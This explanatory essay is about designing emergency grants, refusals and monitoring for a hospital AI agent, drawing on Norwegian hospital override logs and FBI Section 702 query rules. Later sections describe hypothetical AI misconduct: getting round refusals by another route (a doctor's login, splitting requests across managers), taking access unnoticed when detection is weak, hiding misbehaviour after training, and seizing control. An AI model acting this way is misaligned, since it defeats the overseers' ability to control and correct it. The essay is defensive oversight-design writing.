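Sometimes nobody with the right access is available in an emergency. Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed, and their records show what tends to happen to emergency powers.

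### Emergency access in Norwegian hospitals

Clinicians can't always predict whose records they will need. Lillian Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that they must be able to bypass access control in an emergency, when the availability of information matters more than privacy. Hospitals allow access when in doubt, unlike most safety-critical systems, which refuse it.

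*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records. Staff used exceptions to the access rules so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. The logs were also too large, and the reasons recorded in them too uninformative, for anyone to audit them for misuse.

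Later work found much the same. In the Norwegian study of eight hospitals mentioned earlier, overrides made up 17% of all record accesses. Hystad explains that the hospitals had two kinds of override. One was a general exception for legitimate needs that the rules didn't cover, and staff used it 54,096 times in a month. The other was for emergencies, and they used it 67 times.

The emergency override may have stayed rare partly because it was inconvenient. Under the usual safeguards Hystad describes, the user gives a reason, retypes their password, gets access for a limited time and repeats the procedure for each part of the record. National guidelines also tell hospitals to follow up every use as a deviation from the rules. But real emergencies are rarer than ordinary surprises, and staff who had an easier exception seldom needed the harder one. The two counts don't show how much each of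 these reasons mattered.

Staff at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, used the general exception for about 15% of the documents they opened. Among those who used it most, a third didn't deliberately choose the reason they gave. When researchers interviewed 17 frequent users, about half found the procedure irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

Staff at Rikshospitalet looked up records more than a million times in October 2010 alone, too many to review by hand. A trial at Oslo's university hospital used software to look for unusual patterns. The software analysed about 7.3 million lookups and gave an especially high score to 150, few enough for a person to read. Heads of department followed up 29 of them. Hystad doesn't report how many of the 29 were misuse, so it is unclear how well the software chose them.

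The prospect of review can also discourage people too much. In one survey of 395 health workers that Hystad cites, 5.1% had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the log would show it. Some staff also bypass access rules that get in their way. Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, found that staff in two of four hospital trusts had lent each other their logins, and that the trusts did not systematically check who had access to what.

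### An emergency grant prepared in advance

An overseer can prepare for emergencies in five steps:

1. List the emergencies that are likely enough to plan for, and write a grant for each while nobody is in a hurry.
2. Make each grant cover one action on one object, for minutes instead of days.
3. Let a person start it. The AI may ask, but can't declare the emergency itself.
4. Send an automatic alert to somebody other than the person who started it.
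5. Review every use within a few days, and act on the result.

For the antibiotic, the prepared grant could let the senior nurse on the ward confirm one of the AI's drafts if the on-call pharmacist hasn't answered within ten minutes. The draft may change only the delivery time of a single order, and the permission expires after 15 minutes. The order system alerts the chief pharmacist and the director. The AI still can't confirm its own draft, because that is above the ceiling. In an emergency, a different person may confirm the draft, but it still has to be confirmed.

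If the review finds that the emergency was real and the nurse acted sensibly, the hospital should tell the nurse so, or the next nurse may hesitate. If the AI described an emergency that didn't exist, the director should suspend the prepared grant until somebody knows why it did so. If the same emergency happens every week, it has become a normal need, and the hospital should change the on-call rota or the ordinary grant. Staff at the Norwegian hospitals used the general exception largely for ordinary needs of this kind.

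### Do written reasons change behaviour?

The nurse would also have to enter a reason. Bodies that control access often require written reasons, and the FBI's searches of intercepted messages are a well-documented example of how that requirement works in practice.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies use American companies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each person. Messages to and from Americans end up in the collection too. FBI staff may search part of it for an American's name or phone number, but only if specific facts suggest the search will find foreign intelligence. Until 2024 they could also search for evidence of a crime.

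The history comes from *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general. In 2018 the surveillance court found that FBI staff had repeatedly broken the rules and kept poor records of why they searched. Since 2019, staff have had to give a written reason for each search about an American. The counts in the table come from annual reports by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

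| Twelve months to November | Searches about Americans | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | (Written reasons already required) |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | From June and August, searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in, and a lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more. New guidance in November |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Compulsory yearly training from December 2021, and extra approval for sensitive searches from March |
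| 2023 | 57,094 | Reasons required before the search, and escalating penalties for repeated negligence |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, a supervisor or lawyer must approve each search about an American, and the Justice Department audits all of them |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the 2024 law |

Much of the fall in searches after 2021 needs explaining before any rule gets credit for it. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came from a single investigation into foreign hackers, in which the FBI looked up possible victims. Without them, the total would have been roughly 1.1 million, and the drop to 119,383 would be 89% instead of 96%. The counts are also too high for batches, because if a user marks one search term in a batch as American, the system counts every term in the batch as American.

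The written-reason rule of 2019 can't have caused the fall on its own. Staff had worked under it for about two years before the fall, and searches rose during that time even excluding those from the hacking case. Serious violations also continued, including a batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

DOJ OIG's account suggests why the rule was so weak. Staff had to give a reason after running the search, before they could read the contents of the messages it found. They could pick the reason from a list and use one reason for a whole batch of searches. The prompt appeared only if the user marked the search term as American. In 2021 more than 60,000 searches were mislabeled, over 90% of them because the user had failed to mark an American term. Many other improper searches were accidents. The system included Section 702 data by default, so people searched it without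 knowing and couldn't have given a good reason in advance.

The 2021 change of default dealt with those accidents directly. ODNI reports that the monthly number of searches fell substantially after the changes made that June and August. The lawyers' approval for large batches began at about the same time, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

A stricter version of the written-reason rule may have done more. In 2023 the FBI began to require the written reason before the search, and the number of searches fell by half. The Dayton Daily News reported that ODNI listed this change as one of several possible causes. The new penalties also took effect that year, and in September the FBI removed the data from a system that many of its staff used. The number of searches then fell by another 90% when the FBI began to require prior approval, which its leaders at first allowed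 only lawyers to give.

Written reasons still have a use that the totals don't capture, because they help auditors more than they restrain the people who write them. In 2018 the court noted that without written reasons, Justice Department reviewers could hardly judge whether a search was proper. Outside reviewers also uncovered the later violations.

Fewer searches aren't necessarily better, either. DOJ OIG found that most of the remaining violations were slips such as typing errors, but several officials worried that staff now avoid searches they ought to run and could miss a threat. The inspector general had only one year of data under the new law and wouldn't conclude that the problems were over. The law also lets the FBI skip approval for a batch search in an emergency, but according to ODNI, it never did so in the year to November 2025. This contrasts with Norway, and could mean that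 the exception is well designed or that people are afraid to use it.

Having to write a reason would probably restrain an AI even less than it does an FBI agent, because an AI can write a thousand fluent reasons in a minute. The hospital should make the AI fill in fields that somebody can check, such as the order number, the fault and the record that shows it, with a separate entry for every draft. Defaults and prior approval, the rules that seem to have mattered most at the FBI, don't depend on how well a reason is written.

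### How to refuse

When the director turns a request down, they should tell the AI why, what it can have instead and what evidence would change the answer. The surveillance court gave this kind of refusal on 20 February 2025, when it rejected the government's plan to use Section 702 against the international drug trade. According to ODNI, the court found the plan generally lawful but said two agencies' procedures had to spell out a stricter standard for information about Americans. The government amended the procedures, and the court approved the plan on 9 April.

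For full write access to medication orders, the hospital's refusal could say:

- **Reason:** drafting meets the two-hour target, and a wrong change under full access could reach a patient before anyone saw it.
- **Offer:** the drafting permission, on the terms above.
- **What would reopen the question:** ward records showing that patients are harmed while drafts wait for a pharmacist, and 3,000 drafts in a row of which none would have caused serious harm if nobody had checked it.

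At 40 drafts a day, 3,000 drafts would take 75 days. By the formula for clean records, they would support the claim that the rate of serious harm is below 0.1%. Meeting both conditions would earn the AI a new review, but the director could still refuse the request. Naming the evidence is risky because it gives the AI a target, so the director should publish the standard but keep the timing and content of the test drafts secret.

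Some refusals have no such conditions. If the AI asks to confirm its own drafts, the honest answer is that only the board can change the rule. Inventing a standard the AI could never meet would just lead to more requests.

### Watching for another route

After a refusal, the AI may find another way to do its task, which is often what the hospital wants. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an agent, for example, it returns an instruction to look for a safer method. The new method is unacceptable if it produces the effect that the director refused. The AI may alert a pharmacist to a late order, but it may not use a doctor's login. Sending a busy doctor forty filled-in corrections to click through is harder to judge, because the doctor technically makes each change but may not read any of them.

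The AI could also reach the same result piece by piece, for example by asking one manager for permission to edit times and another for permission to edit doses. All the managers should therefore share one register of refusals, and the hospital should monitor the actual changes to orders as well as the AI's requests. After the director refuses write access, the order system could flag every change that did not start with a doctor or pass through a pharmacist, whichever program made it.

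Section 702 may offer a human example of a second route. The American Prospect reports that the surveillance court told intelligence agencies to rebuild certain filter tools to follow the rules on searches for Americans' information. The opinion was still secret when the magazine reported this. If staff could use a filter to find what they would otherwise have searched for, some of the fall in the official search counts might reflect a switch from searches to filters.

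### Could refusals teach an AI to take?

An AI that hears "no" too often might stop asking. Count full access as worth 1 to the AI. Let a be what it gets on average by asking, s the chance that it can take the access unnoticed, and c what it loses if somebody catches it. Taking then pays better than asking if

s − (1 − s)c > a

Suppose c is 5 and the hospital misses 90% of such attempts, so taking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If the director approves one request in five and refuses the rest with nothing, asking is worth only 0.2, so the AI does better by taking. If every refusal comes with a smaller grant worth 0.6, asking is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the AI does better by asking. Better detection can also remove the incentive to take. If the hospital catches 20% of attempts instead of 10%, taking is worth −0.2, and even an AI whose requests are always refused has no reason to try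 it.

The AI doesn't need to do this calculation for the pattern to appear, because training can favour whichever behaviour has worked. A deployed model usually doesn't change each time someone refuses it, but refusals could affect later behaviour if the supplier trains the next version on the hospital's logs, or if the AI keeps notes between tasks. The director can ask the supplier whether it trains on the logs, and can read the notes.

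Punishment alone can make matters worse. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which developers catch an AI misbehaving and train it to stop. Each round removes only the misbehaviour they can see, which leaves an AI that is better at hiding the rest. Eventually they see none and believe they have solved the problem. The scenario is fictional, but it is a good reason to investigate why an AI sought more resources, permissions or power, as well as penalising it.

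### Granting what is cheap and harmless

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, suggests removing some of an AI's motive to misbehave. Training may have given the AI preferences that nobody intended, and some of these are very easy to satisfy. For example, it might care about getting a high score on each task. Developers could record a high score without using it to change the model that people rely on. They would do this only if they hadn't caught the AI behaving dangerously and if it didn't make the AI less useful or more ambitious. The AI would then have little to gain by misbehaving, and it would risk losing the high scores.

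The proposal includes a way to set the amount. Developers look for a reward that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it likes best. If all its unintended preferences are cheap, it should then cooperate unless its chance of successfully seizing control exceeds

0.99 × its confidence that the developers will keep their promise

An AI that fully trusts them would need a chance above 99%, while one that trusts them only 60% would need just over 59%. A broken promise therefore does more damage than a refusal, so an overseer shouldn't promise an AI anything that the next budget might cancel.

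A common objection is that this rewards asking. If staff quickly approve every small request from the hospital AI, it may send hundreds, and they will get used to clicking "approve". Small grants can also add up to a dangerous combination. Redwood Research's design partly avoids this, because the reward depends on good conduct and the AI doesn't have to ask for it each time. The hospital could likewise set a standing "allow" rule for harmless requests, such as a copy of the lift maintenance timetable. It would still have to check anything new against what the AI already holds.

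Redwood Research itself raises a more troubling difficulty. Suppose 90% of an AI's unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a long-term desire for power. Once the developers have satisfied the 90%, only the desire for power remains. A satisfied AI might also try less hard. Its preferences may be hard to discover in the first place. When the author tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, it generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $55 donation to charity, which the author then made.

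The proposal is an argument with two trial conversations behind it, so it is not evidence that granting small requests makes real systems safer. Redwood Research also excludes requests that would help an AI gain power over the long term, even small ones, and extra computing or a wider permission can easily do that. The director can give the hospital AI the lift timetable without much thought, but the proposal does not cover requests (a), (b) or (c), however kindly the AI worded them.
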